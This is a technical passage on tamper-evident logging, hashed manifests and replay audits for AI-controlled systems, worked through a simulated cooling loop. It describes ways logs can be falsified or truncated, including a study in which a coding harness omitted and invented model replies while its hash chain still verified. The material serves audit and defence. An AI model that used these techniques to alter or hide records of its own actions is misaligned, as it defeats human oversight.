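The operator should store each file under its hash, since the manifest doesn't contain the prompts themselves. The harness should also hash the finished manifest and write that hash into every decision's log entries, so that an auditor can tell which frozen configuration decision 412 used. Real manifests are longer. The one in Tan's wing-spar case has 61 entries.

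### Canonical form, step by step

A hash depends on bytes, and there are many ways to write the same content. Here are two versions of a small settings file.

File A:

```json
{"peak_limit_c": 90.0, "max_step": 20, "valid_from": "2026-03-01T09:00:00+01:00"}
```

File B:

```json
{"max_step":20,"peak_limit_c":90,"valid_from":"2026-03-01T08:00:00Z"}
```

Both files set the same limit, the same maximum step and the same moment from which they apply. Their hashes are unrelated because the order, the spaces, the spelling of 90 and the time zone differ. A harness that hashed the files as they stand would refuse to run even though no setting had changed. To prevent this, the harness first puts the content into canonical form:

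1. **Check the raw file.** *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording AI decisions, rejects duplicate keys before ordinary software reads the file. If "max_step" appeared twice, as 20 and as 40, one program might use the 20 and another the 40. AIREP also rejects an invisible byte-order mark at the start of a file and numbers that aren't finite.
2. **Convert the timestamps.** File A's 09:00 in a zone one hour ahead becomes 08:00 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). *MultiChain Blockchain Data Provenance for Deterministic Stream Processing with Kafka Streams* (2026) does this for weather records and fixes the precision at one second.
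3. **Sort the keys.** "max_step" moves ahead of "peak_limit_c".
4. **Write each number in one way.** File A's 90.0 becomes 90. *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026) reports a similar case, in which rewriting 34 as 34.0 changed an ordinary checksum but not an identifier based on canonical form. Changing 34 to 43 changed both, as it should.
5. **Remove spaces and line breaks between the elements.** This also removes the difference between Windows and Unix line endings there. A line break inside a string, such as a prompt with several lines, is part of the content and stays. The project therefore has to choose one line ending for its prompt files and keep to it.
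6. **Encode the text as UTF-8 and hash it.**

Both files then become the text of File B and have the same hash.

The usual reference for canonical JSON is RFC 8785, *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020). It builds on JavaScript's rules for writing values, sorts the keys and restricts the input to a stricter form of JSON. IB², AIREP and others use it, although it is an informational document, not an official internet standard.

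JCS doesn't cover everything in the list above. It treats timestamps as ordinary strings, so with JCS alone the two files would still have different hashes. It also leaves Unicode text unchanged. An "é" can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, which look identical but hash differently. *Same Data, Different Bytes* points to a Unicode standard, Normalization Form C, that handles this. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for authorising payments, includes the treatment of empty fields among the things to settle in advance. For the cooling loop, someone has to decide whether a missing noise seed means the same as a seed set to null.

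JCS handles numbers as JavaScript does, so it represents every integer exactly only up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion). Above that, two different random seeds can be rounded to the same number and therefore produce the same hash. The manifest therefore stores its seeds as strings.

Some software only sorts the keys and removes the spaces, as *Post-Quantum Authentication Protocol for Internet of Medical Things* (2026) does with two options in Python's JSON library. The output can differ from that of the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), because Python writes 90.0 as 90.0 and JCS writes it as 90. The label "canonical JSON" is therefore too vague for a manifest, which should name the exact scheme.

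Canonical form suits settings better than prompts. *AEX* (2026), which signs records of calls to language models, deliberately treats 1 and 1.0 in JSON as the same number. That makes sense for a solver setting, but "90" and "90.0" in a prompt are different texts, and a model may respond to them differently. The harness should therefore hash prompt files and final prompts exactly as they are.

Hashing also requires care with order. JCS sorts keys but leaves lists in their original order, which is right for a list of messages because their order affects the model. *JudgeArena* ignores order when it hashes the list of prompts sampled for a run, so matching hashes can show that two runs covered the same prompts, but not that they did so in the same order.

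### A hazard-analysis tool that logs hashes

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in the way a system is controlled, such as a brake command that comes too late. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool that uses an LLM to draft these analyses, and applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included unlogged model calls, unnoticed changes of model version, and changes to the tool's "constitution", a list of principles that it adds to the prompt.

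The tool now writes a `run_manifest.json` file for every run. It contains the versions of the tool and of Python, the code commit, the model's name, the temperature, the seed and the full command line. It also contains SHA-256 hashes of the constitution and of the description of the system under analysis. If automatic checks find errors, the tool blocks the PDF and email versions of the report unless an engineer gives a written reason, which goes into the manifest.

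A second file, `llm_calls.jsonl`, records each model call on one line, with the time, the step of the analysis, the model and its settings, the hashes and lengths of the prompt and reply, the token counts, the delay and any error. To limit how much sensitive text it keeps, the tool saves the full prompt and reply only if the user asks for them.

Storing hashes instead of full text by default makes an audit harder. One of the tool's principles requires a record "sufficient to reconstruct what was asked and answered", which hashes alone can't provide. An auditor might be able to rebuild the first prompt from the saved inputs and the code, but not the raw replies or the later prompts that depend on them. The operator should turn on full-text logging for actions tested in a safety-relevant simulation.

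Tetteh and colleagues claim that their tool provides a trail of hashes, not identical output, because they can't make the model repeat its output. The tool passes on the seed and temperature, but it calls models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter doesn't guarantee that a provider will honour the seed, and it may send a repeated request to a different system. In a test with three seeds, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe control actions every time. Claude Sonnet 4, whose provider ignores the seed, listed 253 on average, with a standard deviation of about 17.

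The paper argues that the manifest makes such drift detectable, though not preventable. This is convincing for the constitution and the system description, which the tool hashes, but less so for the model, which the manifest identifies only by name. If the provider changed the model but kept the name, the replies might change, but the auditor couldn't tell this from ordinary random variation.

### Two other records: inference runs and spacecraft images

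Verma's proposed run record covers much more of the software beneath the model. Besides revisions of the model and its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), it includes the engine, the container, the graphics driver, the type and number of processors, and the number format of the weights. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, which found that among papers that ran models locally but released no code, only about 36 percent named the engine. When the survey's team changed only the engine, one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. For the cooling loop, recording only that the same model was used is therefore not enough, even if the operator has the weights.

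Verma also recommends an automatic check that rejects a run if required fields are missing, a hash doesn't match any stored file, or a revision has a movable name such as "main". The book's sample record would benefit from a stricter check, because it gives one version number as "12.x" and one number format as "auto", neither of which identifies what ran. The sample is only illustrative, and Verma doesn't supply software for it.

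Even a complete manifest may not be enough to reproduce the output exactly. Verma distinguishes the manifest from a "replay bundle", which adds the prompts, outputs, random states, an image of the software environment, and a trace of how the engine grouped and cached requests.

Scientific software produced similar records before language models were involved. rms-nav's *Reproducibility Envelope (Provenance)* describes a package that processes spacecraft images, such as those from the Cassini mission to Saturn. The package attaches a record to each result with the code version, hashes of configuration files and lists of the data and methods used. Two runs with identical inputs produce byte-identical records except for the start time, so the comparison omits that field. Comparisons of cooling-loop runs should also omit the launch time, but they should include the sensor time of 14:02:05 because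 it is part of the data.

The record is "frozen" only in that the program can't alter it after creating it. The package notes whatever files it finds, and someone has to compare the run with an earlier one to find a difference. This is a weaker safeguard than refusing to start when the files have changed.

Hashing configuration files exactly as they are causes false alarms, because even adding a comment changes the hash. These alarms are a nuisance but safe, because someone can look at the file and see that only a comment changed.

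Other choices can hide real differences. If the code has uncommitted changes, the record contains the word "dirty" instead of a commit, so an auditor can't tell which version the changes started from. A harness for safety-relevant runs should refuse to start in that state. rms-nav also lists its SPICE kernels, the files with the positions of planets and spacecraft, by filename and without hashes. If someone replaced a kernel with a different file of the same name, the record would stay the same. The list is also sorted, so it doesn't preserve the order in which SPICE loaded the files, which can decide which one takes priority when they overlap.

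### Where the standard formats fit

An operator can use existing formats for parts of the record. W3C PROV, the web standard that *PROV-AGENT* extends, can describe relationships, such as that a simulation used a certain plant description and produced the 86.2 °C result. It doesn't specify which hashes to take or how to put the files into canonical form.

In-toto, which comes from software security, records the steps that produced a piece of software as signed statements with hashes of the inputs and outputs. It also lets a project define who may carry out each step. For the cooling loop, it could show that the simulator's container came from commit f02b9d4.

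A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, usually in the SPDX or CycloneDX format. If a numerical library turns out to have a bug, the operator can search the bills of materials for every container with the faulty version, then search the manifests for the affected runs. A bill of materials doesn't include the solver settings, the prompt or the result, so it can't replace a manifest.

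### Inputs that the operator can't freeze

A name such as "latest" points to the newest version, so the software can change while the manifest stays the same. *ForkSCOPE* reports that model names can also come to point to different versions. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) adds that built-in prompts and safety filters can change along with the weights. It recommends always using a fixed name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" instead of "gpt-4o", and recording it with the run. With a hosted model, the operator still has to trust the provider that a dated name refers to the same version. Container tags and code branches can also change what they point to, but the operator can record a digest or commit and check it.

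Remote tools are harder to freeze. Suppose the model can query a web service for the coolant's heat capacity. The operator can freeze the tool's definition but not the service itself. If the service later corrects the value, the same query will return a different result even though the manifest still matches. The best solution is to keep a local copy of the data with its own hash. If that isn't possible, the harness should log every response.

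A remote tool may also supply its own description, as in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Because the model reads this description, the harness should hash it at launch and refuse to run if it has changed, just as it would with a local file.

Some settings are outside the user's control. Stenstrom and colleagues point out that with a closed model, whose weights only the provider has, no customer can control the serving route, numerical precision and request limits all at once. Even with open weights, the choice of provider matters. They ran the same 27-billion-parameter model through three providers at the same stated precision, and it scored 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference, but two of the providers also had limits that interfered with the test. One accepted at most four images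 per request, while some tasks needed thirteen. The other advertised replies of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768.

When the provider hides a setting, the manifest should mark it as "not exposed" rather than include a guessed value. If the operator can test a limit, such as the maximum reply length, the manifest should list both the measured and advertised values.

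## Making changes to the log detectable

The manifest covers files that exist before a run. The event log grows during the run, so the manifest cannot include its hash. The usual way to check that the log is intact is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

### The hash chain, step by step

The harness puts each entry *r*ᵢ into canonical form and computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

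where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means "followed by". The first entry has no predecessor, so the project has to choose a starting value *h*₀. *halo-record*, an open-source logging package for AI agents, uses 64 zeros. The harness stores each entry with the previous hash and its own hash, and the newest hash is the head of the chain. To verify the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the start and compares.

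Here are three shortened entries from decision 412 in the cooling loop, with invented four-character hashes.

| | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valve at 40 percent, coolant at 84.0 °C | 0000 | 7b1e |
| 2 | Set valve to 55 percent | 7b1e | c409 |
| 3 | Peak of 86.2 °C within ten minutes | c409 | 2da6 |

If someone later changes the 55 to 50, the hash of 7b1e followed by the new text is 91f3, not c409, so entry 2 fails. Entry 3 still passes because neither it nor the hash it refers to has changed. If the editor also replaces entry 2's own hash with 91f3, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because it still lists c409 as the previous hash. The editor can fix that too by putting 91f3 into entry 3 and recomputing its hash.

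| What the editor changes | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 50 | passes | fails | passes | 2da6 |
| Also entry 2's own hash | passes | passes | fails | 2da6 |
| Also both hashes in entry 3 | passes | passes | passes | e85a |

A failed check doesn't always point to the edited entry. In the second row, entry 3 fails although its content is genuine. It helps if the verifier also reports the kind of break. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for AI agents, distinguishes a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash and a wrong hash for the entry itself.

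Every check passes in the last row, so only someone who knows that the head used to be 2da6 can tell that the log has changed.

### What the operator can still do

Recomputing a chain is quick and requires no secret, so an operator who holds the whole log can delete an entry, renumber the later ones and recompute their hashes. If the gate refused a proposal of 65 percent before admitting one of 60 percent, the operator could delete the refusal and present the 60 percent proposal as the first attempt.

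Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier, because no hashes need to be recomputed. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a screening system for AI-designed genetic sequences, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain itself. Without entry 3, the cooling loop's log is a valid chain of two entries, and the simulator appears never to have run.

*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), a benchmark in which language models manage investment portfolios, hashes what the model saw and decided in each round of trading and includes the result in the next round's hash. Qu and Chen claim only that this checks the "integrity of a provided store", and they state that it gives no protection if someone replaces the whole store and recomputes the hashes. All the runs in their main experiment pass the check. This is good evidence against damaged files and careless edits, but a store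 rewritten with recomputed hashes would also have passed.

### Keys that the agent does not hold

The simplest improvement is to protect each hash with a secret key. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs each hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A message authentication code (MAC) is similar, but the same secret key creates and checks the code. In both cases, an agent that can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't recompute a valid chain.

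*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a MAC-protected chain with ten entries per log. The attacks changed a field, removed a middle entry, swapped two entries, replaced a code with random characters, or forged the first entry and adjusted the link after it. The verifier detected all 500 attempts. However, no attack cut off the end of the log or used the key, so the result mainly confirms that the code works as designed.

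An operator who controls the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again. The key therefore belongs in a separate signing service, preferably one run by a different team. The service also has to keep a record of what it has signed and reject a second version of the same entry. Otherwise the harness could submit the rewritten log for new signatures.

If the key has to stay on the logging machine, an intruder might steal it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, limited the damage by having the logging machine replace the key with its hash after every entry and destroy the old key. The logging machine shares the starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. An intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101 but can't work out the earlier keys from it, and so can't forge entries 1 to 100. Schneier and Kelsey built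 on earlier work, including Haber and Stornetta's 1991 method for timestamping documents. Bellare and Yee were the first to define the property that the changing key provides.

The intruder can still cut off the end of the log. Ma and Tsudik note in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an intruder would naturally want to do this, because the newest entries show the break-in. The trusted machine can't detect the cut while the log is open, because it has no record of how many entries there should be. Ma and Tsudik fold each new signature into one running signature for the whole log, from which nobody can feasibly remove a part. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) claims full protection against truncation for a newer system, Nitro, which also combines changing keys with a running code.

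A simulation run ends, so its log can have a final entry that marks it as complete. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logger writes this entry when the log closes and then destroys the key, so a later intruder can't create a new ending. The cooling loop's harness could do the same and include the number of entries. An auditor should treat a log without a closing entry as incomplete, but not necessarily as evidence of tampering. As *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains, a crash can destroy entries that were still in memory. An attacker can also crash the machine on purpose to hide tampering.

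### Write-once storage and outside witnesses

Cryptography can expose a deletion but not prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey recommended preventing it with media that nobody can overwrite, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. The modern equivalent is cloud storage with an object lock, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. *aiAuthZ* suggests it as one place to keep the head hash.

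Write-once storage preserves whatever it receives, including a false log. An operator who owns the account could also store a doctored version in a second location and send the auditor there. Someone other than the operator therefore needs a record of the genuine log, made at the time of the run.

A witness, a party outside the operator's control, makes such changes detectable. In *halo-record*, the witness periodically receives only the number of entries and the head hash, so no prompts or plant data have to leave the plant. Suppose that at 14:10 it stores "3 entries, 2da6" for the cooling loop. The rewritten log now fails the check because its head hash is e85a, and the shortened log fails because it has only two entries. If the log has grown to 500 entries by the time of the audit, the auditor recomputes the head hash from the first three and compares it with 2da6.

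Log entries are protected only once the witness receives the hash. The proof in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which covers a similar design with saved checkpoints, explicitly excludes the removal of entries written after the latest checkpoint. With hourly reports, the cooling loop's operator would have up to an hour to remove an embarrassing refusal. A count and a hash take up only about 40 bytes, so the harness can easily report after every decision.

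The witness also has to be someone the auditor trusts. *halo-record* can store the witness's data in a local file, but its documentation says a witness you run yourself won't convince your customers. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, hopes to fund it with a hosted witness service, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. The argument is correct, although he has a commercial interest in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues write hashes to a blockchain instead.

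If there are several witnesses, an operator might show them different versions of the log. The designers of Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, called this a split view. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), they wanted users to compare what they had received but left the method for later. Syta and colleagues later proposed that a group of independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. *NovaFabric* adopts this for records of AI agents and adds a timestamp from an outside service. A timestamp alone would be weaker because it shows only that a hash existed by a certain time, so the operator could timestamp two versions of a log and choose between them later.

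An operator could also hide entire runs. Suppose the cooling loop's engineers run the simulation ten times, log every run correctly, and show the auditor only the one that passed. Schneier and Kelsey's logging machine registers with the trusted machine when it starts a log, so a whole log can't disappear unnoticed. The harness can similarly send the manifest's hash and a run number to the witness before each run. An auditor who finds ten registrations but only one log can ask about the other nine runs.

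### Merkle trees and short proofs

To show that entry 2 belongs to a chain with a million entries and a known head, the operator has to hand over every later entry, even if the auditor needs only entry 2. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

Add a fourth entry to the cooling loop's log, "Accepted". The software then computes:

1. The hash of each entry: *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and *L*₄.
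2. The hash of each pair: *A* = H(*L*₁ ‖ *L*₂) and *B* = H(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄).
3. The root: H(*A* ‖ *B*).

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, *L*₁ and *B*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *L*₂, combines it with *L*₁ to get *A*, combines that with *B*, and compares the result with the root that the witness holds. If someone had changed the 55 to 50, the result would not match the root.

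This is called an inclusion proof. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a tree with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For the eight entries of one decision, it needs three. For a million entries, or 125,000 decisions, it needs about 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

The log keeps growing, so the witness must also check that each new root extends the old one. Certificate Transparency provides a second kind of short proof, a consistency proof, which shows that the old tree is the beginning of the new one. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, applies the idea to AI agents. Under the draft, witnesses check consistency before countersigning a root and publish their signatures where the log's operator can't alter them.

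A Merkle tree still needs the witness, because an operator can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain, and nobody will notice unless someone else has the old root.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signatures and Merkle trees to investigate accidents involving groups of AI-controlled machines. Each command carries its author's signature, the hashes of the messages it responds to, and the effect it should have. At the end of each time window, the recorder signs a Merkle root and links it to the previous one. The machine vendor, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same root, so the operator can't replace it unnoticed.

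In simulated accidents, Du and Chen added forged messages to this signed record and to an unsigned copy. The analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials with the unsigned copy, but its verdict from the signed record didn't change. They rightly call the underlying guarantee a mechanism check, since forgeries that fail verification never enter the analysis. The deletion tests are more informative. Surviving messages and delivery receipts referred to the deleted messages, so the software could flag every deletion and identify the missing message's author. It then reported a range of possible responsibility instead of a single value.

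*Audita* also describes completeness as cryptographically checkable, but states that this assumes the machines influence each other only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination off that channel, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. The system also assumes that nobody steals a signing key, and Du and Chen have not yet tested it on physical robots.

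### Guessable values and salted commitments

An operator may want to give an auditor the log with some values replaced by hashes, but anyone can still guess a short value, such as one of the 101 possible valve positions. Similarly, a list of employees is enough to reveal who approved a move. *halo-record* replaces the arguments of tool calls with hashes and redacted summaries, but its project page doesn't mention any protection against guessing.

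A salted commitment solves this. For each value *v*, the harness generates a long random number *s*, the salt, and logs only

*c* = H(*s* ‖ *v*)

It keeps *s* and *v* in a restricted store. With a salt of 128 random bits, someone who sees only *c* would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each of the 101 positions, which is infeasible. To disclose the value, the operator gives the auditor *s* and *v*, and the auditor recomputes *c*. The operator can't later claim that the valve position was 50, because it is also infeasible to find another salt that gives the same *c* with 50.

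This salt has to stay secret, unlike the salts that websites store next to password hashes. If *s* appeared in the log, 101 guesses would again be enough to find the value. Each value also needs its own salt. With a shared one, two readings of 55 would produce the same commitment, and an outsider could see that the valve hadn't moved. The keyed hashes that Shah and Kathrotia suggest for identifiers also prevent guessing, but revealing the key to prove one value lets people guess all the others.

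Inclusion proofs can leak information in the same way. The proof for entry 2 contains *L*₁, the hash of the neighbouring entry. That entry holds a valve position and a temperature, and there may be only about 100,000 plausible combinations, so someone with the proof could hash each one until the result matches *L*₁. The harness should therefore add a secret salt to each entry before building the tree.

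Salts also let the operator erase data without breaking the chain. The chain covers the commitment, so the log still verifies after the operator destroys *s* and *v*. *aiAuthZ* similarly clears encrypted contents while keeping their hashes, and describes the contents as unrecoverable afterwards. That holds for a long prompt, but someone could still guess a short value from its hash unless the hash is salted.

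### Events that never reached the log

Signatures and witnesses protect entries only after the harness has written them. They don't reveal whether the harness failed to write an entry or wrote a false one.

Zhao proves the point about missing entries with two imagined histories. In the first, every valve move obeys the rule. The second is identical except for one additional move that breaks the rule and never enters the log. The entries, the signatures and the witness's hashes are the same in both, so any method that relies only on them must give the same verdict for both, and "every move obeyed the rule" would be wrong for the second. The *halo-record* documentation is therefore too optimistic in presenting the witness as the remedy for entries that an operator never writes, because a witness that receives only a count and a hash can't detect an event that never entered the chain.

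In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made aider, a coding harness, falsify its own log during the run. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A separate ledger, which recorded the harness's traffic with the model and the processes the harness started, exposed the falsification in all 28.

Logs can also be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding harness, rejects replies that contain several tool calls at once. It logged neither these replies nor its rejections, so 19 of its 28 records from runs with GPT-5.5 were incomplete. A hash chain would not have revealed the gaps, because the missing entries were never logged. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks, mostly with the help of language models, and found none that keeps a record an outsider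 can check without trusting the framework.

A second record that the harness doesn't write helps reveal changes to the log. Dai and colleagues compare the log with such a record, the ledger, in both directions: an event that is only in the ledger is missing from the log, and one that is only in the log may be invented. With rules fixed before the runs, they found 64 of 66 planted changes. The search for invented or altered entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls also matched the ledger exactly, so a provider can supply evidence of the calls if it keeps and releases its copies. For the cooling loop, the second record could combine a log of traffic to and from the model with a log that the simulator writes.

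Two records can agree and still be false if the data was altered before it reached either of them. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test into a passed one before the model or the harness received the result, so the log and the recorded traffic with the model contained the same false statement. The change was detectable only because the ledger had separately recorded the error code of the test process. In the cooling loop, a faulty converter could turn a true temperature of 94 °C into 84 °C before any software reads it. The prompt, the reply, the log and the witness's hash would then all be consistent with 84 °C, and only a separate measurement of the coolant could show the error.

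## Replaying a run from recorded model outputs

If the parser misreads a reply or the gate compares the wrong values, the harness accurately records the incorrect result, and the hash chain still verifies. A replay can find such errors because it runs the parser, the gate and the simulator again on the model's stored replies.

### The algorithm

For the cooling loop, the replay software first checks the log and the files in the manifest, then starts the simulator from the stored initial state. For each model call it does the following:

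1. **Assemble the request.** The harness fills the template with 84.0 °C and 40 percent, as it did in the original run.
2. **Hash the request and look up the reply.** The log holds each reply under the hash of the request that produced it. If the hash matches, the software returns the stored "55 percent".
3. **Parse the reply** and compare the resulting command with the one in the log.
4. **Apply the gate** and compare its inputs and its decision. If an operator approved the original action, the replay supplies the recorded approval, because asking again would be a new decision.
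5. **Run the simulator** and compare its whole state with the log, not only the peak of 86.2 °C. Some simulators don't repeat exactly, so this comparison may need a tolerance.
6. **Use the recomputed state** for the next request.

At the end, the software checks that it has used every stored reply. A leftover reply means the original run made a call that the replay did not.

Looking up replies by request hash also detects changed prompts, which would go unnoticed if the software simply returned replies in their recorded order. A hash alone is not enough when the harness sends the same request twice and gets different replies, such as "65 percent" and then "55 percent", so the key also needs a counter.

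ActiveGraph, the software that *The Log is the Agent* describes, uses this kind of lookup. Each of its events has the same few fields. A stored reply in the cooling loop might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "id": "evt_731",
  "type": "llm.responded",
  "actor": "valve_advisor",
  "caused_by": "evt_730",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-02T14:02:07Z",
  "payload": {"prompt_hash": "c05a...", "text": "55 percent"}
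}
```

The `caused_by` field holds the identifier of the event that triggered this one, in this case the request. An auditor can follow these fields back from the valve command to the temperature reading.

ActiveGraph stores tool results under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. For model requests, it hashes the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. The paper's list doesn't mention temperature or other decoding settings, so the cooling loop's harness should hash those too. Otherwise, a replay with different decoding settings would return the old reply and hide the change.

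The code around the model also has to behave the same way each time. Under ActiveGraph's rules, it can read the clock, generate random numbers or fetch data only through functions that record the result. For example, the cooling loop's template contains the date, which the harness has to take from the log during a replay. Inserting today's date would change the hash of the first request. ActiveGraph doesn't check for violations in advance, so code that reads the clock directly works normally in the original run and fails only in a later replay.

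### Strict and permissive replay

In a strict replay, ActiveGraph compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference, naming the event. In a permissive replay, the default when someone loads a run, it uses the stored reply if the hash matches and calls the live model if it doesn't.

If an engineer has since changed one word in the cooling loop's template, a strict replay stops at the first request. A permissive replay sends that request to the live model, which might now propose 60 percent. The valve would then stand at 60 percent instead of 55, so the next request would also differ and need another live call. After a single miss, most of what follows can be a new run. An auditor should therefore insist on strict replay, or at least on a list of every live call.

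Permissive replay is more useful for finding out what a change would have done. ActiveGraph can copy a run up to a chosen event and continue from there with different settings. If an engineer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps use stored replies and need no model calls. The cooling loop's engineers could lower the maximum step from 20 points to 10 and replay old runs to see which proposals the gate would now refuse. The stored replies are usable only up to the first changed decision, because after it the plant is in a state that the model was never given.

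The paper's worked example researches three companies for an investor and produces 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs gave byte-identical logs, but both took all their replies from files that come with the software, so the match is evidence about ActiveGraph's code and not about the model.

### Recomputing 96,350 surgical commands

*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using a simulated needle injection beneath the retina. A small neural network, not a language model, proposes five numbers at every step. At first, the numbers shift and tilt the needle towards its entry point. Once the software accepts the needle's line, the needle can move only along that line.

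Each proposal goes through three stages before it becomes a command. A regulator reduces forward movement near the target, fixed rules remove or limit forbidden movements, and a decoder converts the result into physical units. The log contains the value after each stage, along with the observation, the phase of the operation and the settings.

The audit recomputed the whole chain from the stored observation and used the logged intermediate values only for comparison. If a replay of the cooling loop passed the parsed value of 55 from the log to the gate, it would not test the parser.

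The audit also ran the neural network again from its frozen weights, so this part was strictly a rerun rather than a replay. The cooling loop's replay has to start one step later, from the language model's stored reply.

Across 500 simulated operations, the audit reproduced all 96,350 commands exactly, and every change of phase followed the rules. The command count excludes 473 end-of-run probes that the software logged separately.

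You et al. then tested what each rule did by taking a recorded state, switching off that rule alone and recomputing the command. The table shows the five rules. "Feed" is forward movement on the network's own scale, before conversion to physical units.

| Rule | What it does | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal regulation | Reduces feed near the target | Feed rises by 0.00328 |
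| Locked axis | Removes sideways and angular movement after the line is accepted | These channels change by up to 0.00993 |
| Feed cap | Limits each insertion step to 150 µm | Feed rises by 0.27944 |
| Stop band | Blocks forward movement in the last 35 µm | Needle advances a further 0.341 µm |
| Feed floor | Requires some progress during entry | Feed falls by 0.69735 |

In 1,996 cases the rule had been changing the command, and switching it off always moved the command in the direction the team had predicted. In another 3,139 cases the rule was inactive or made no difference, and switching it off changed nothing. Any change in those cases would have shown that the switch also affected something else.

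The same test would work on the cooling loop's gate. Without the 20-point rule, the move from 40 to 55 percent would still be allowed, but the refused proposal of 65 percent would also reach the simulator. An auditor could then confirm that the rule caused the refusal instead of relying on the reason in the log.

Each test covers only one step. The stop band prevents a movement of 0.341 µm, about one percent of the 35 µm band, but without the rule the needle might move forward slightly at every step. You et al. say they did not estimate the effect of disabling a rule for a whole operation.

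They also planted 2,496 violations, one at a time, and tried to locate each from different amounts of evidence. They located none from the outcome of the operation, 44.2 percent from the final action and all of them from the full trace. The full trace had an advantage because the violations were breaches of its own rules. The 44.2 percent result is more informative because it suggests that an investigator with only a log of final commands would fail to locate more than half of the violations.

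A run can replay exactly even when the needle misses its target. In a separate test on 1,500 tasks, the same method brought the needle within 35 µm of the target in only 64.4 percent of cases. The simulator also leaves out tissue, robot dynamics and sensor error, so the audit establishes only that the software computed its commands as declared, not how the method would perform in surgery on a real eye.

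### A journal that replays outcomes but not decisions

A replay can also skip the gate. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated worlds in which several agents act at once. Two agents may try to enter the same cell, so the software has to settle which actions succeed.

Their journal stores the initial state and the changes made in each time step. The replay checks the sequence numbers, the hash of the state before and after each step, and the hash chain. It then applies the recorded changes and compares the rebuilt state with saved checkpoints. It does not call the model or the code that settled the conflicts, so if that code had a bug and let two agents into one cell, the replay would reproduce the error without detecting it. The microsurgical audit would probably have caught a comparable error, since it recomputes each decision.

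In 12 scripted runs with 144 time steps, the replay matched all 156 checkpoints. Chen and colleagues then deleted, duplicated, swapped or altered records, or cut off the end of the journal. With the original final hash stored separately, the replay rejected all 1,332 damaged journals. Without that hash, all 144 journals cut off after a complete time step passed, the same weakness a hash chain has without a witness.

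The journal doesn't cover the fixed description of the world, the configuration, separate text logs, or the internal state of the model and the random number generator. For the cooling loop, such a journal would still verify even if someone had swapped the plant description, so an auditor also needs the manifest. Because the journal lacks the generator's state, nobody can resume the run from it and be sure of getting the same random numbers.

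Replaying older runs was harder. Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the agents' positions in 30 archived runs with language models. They had to exclude 109 of 1,080 time steps because the reconstruction didn't match the recorded observations. Logs that weren't designed for replay may therefore have gaps that appear only when someone tries to replay them.

Logs of runs with several agents must also record the order of the proposals. When the software handled six agents' proposals one after another, reordering the same proposals produced four different outcomes in one conflict and six in another. If two models proposed valve settings for the same cooling loop, the run could be impossible to replay from a log that omitted the order of their proposals.

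### Three proofs that an auditor needs separately

In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) argues against combining such checks into one audit score. Liu extracted simple rules from neural networks trained on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, and built a new controller that chooses among the rules. The audit of this controller has three parts, and each can pass while another fails.

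| Proof | What it would show in the cooling loop | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact chain | Nobody has edited the entries since the run | The parser turned "55 percent" into 95 |
| Environment replay | The same state and command again give 86.2 °C | The gate should have refused the command |
| Resolvable provenance | The gate entry leads to a rule that exists and admits a move from 40 to 55 | The simulator result is false |

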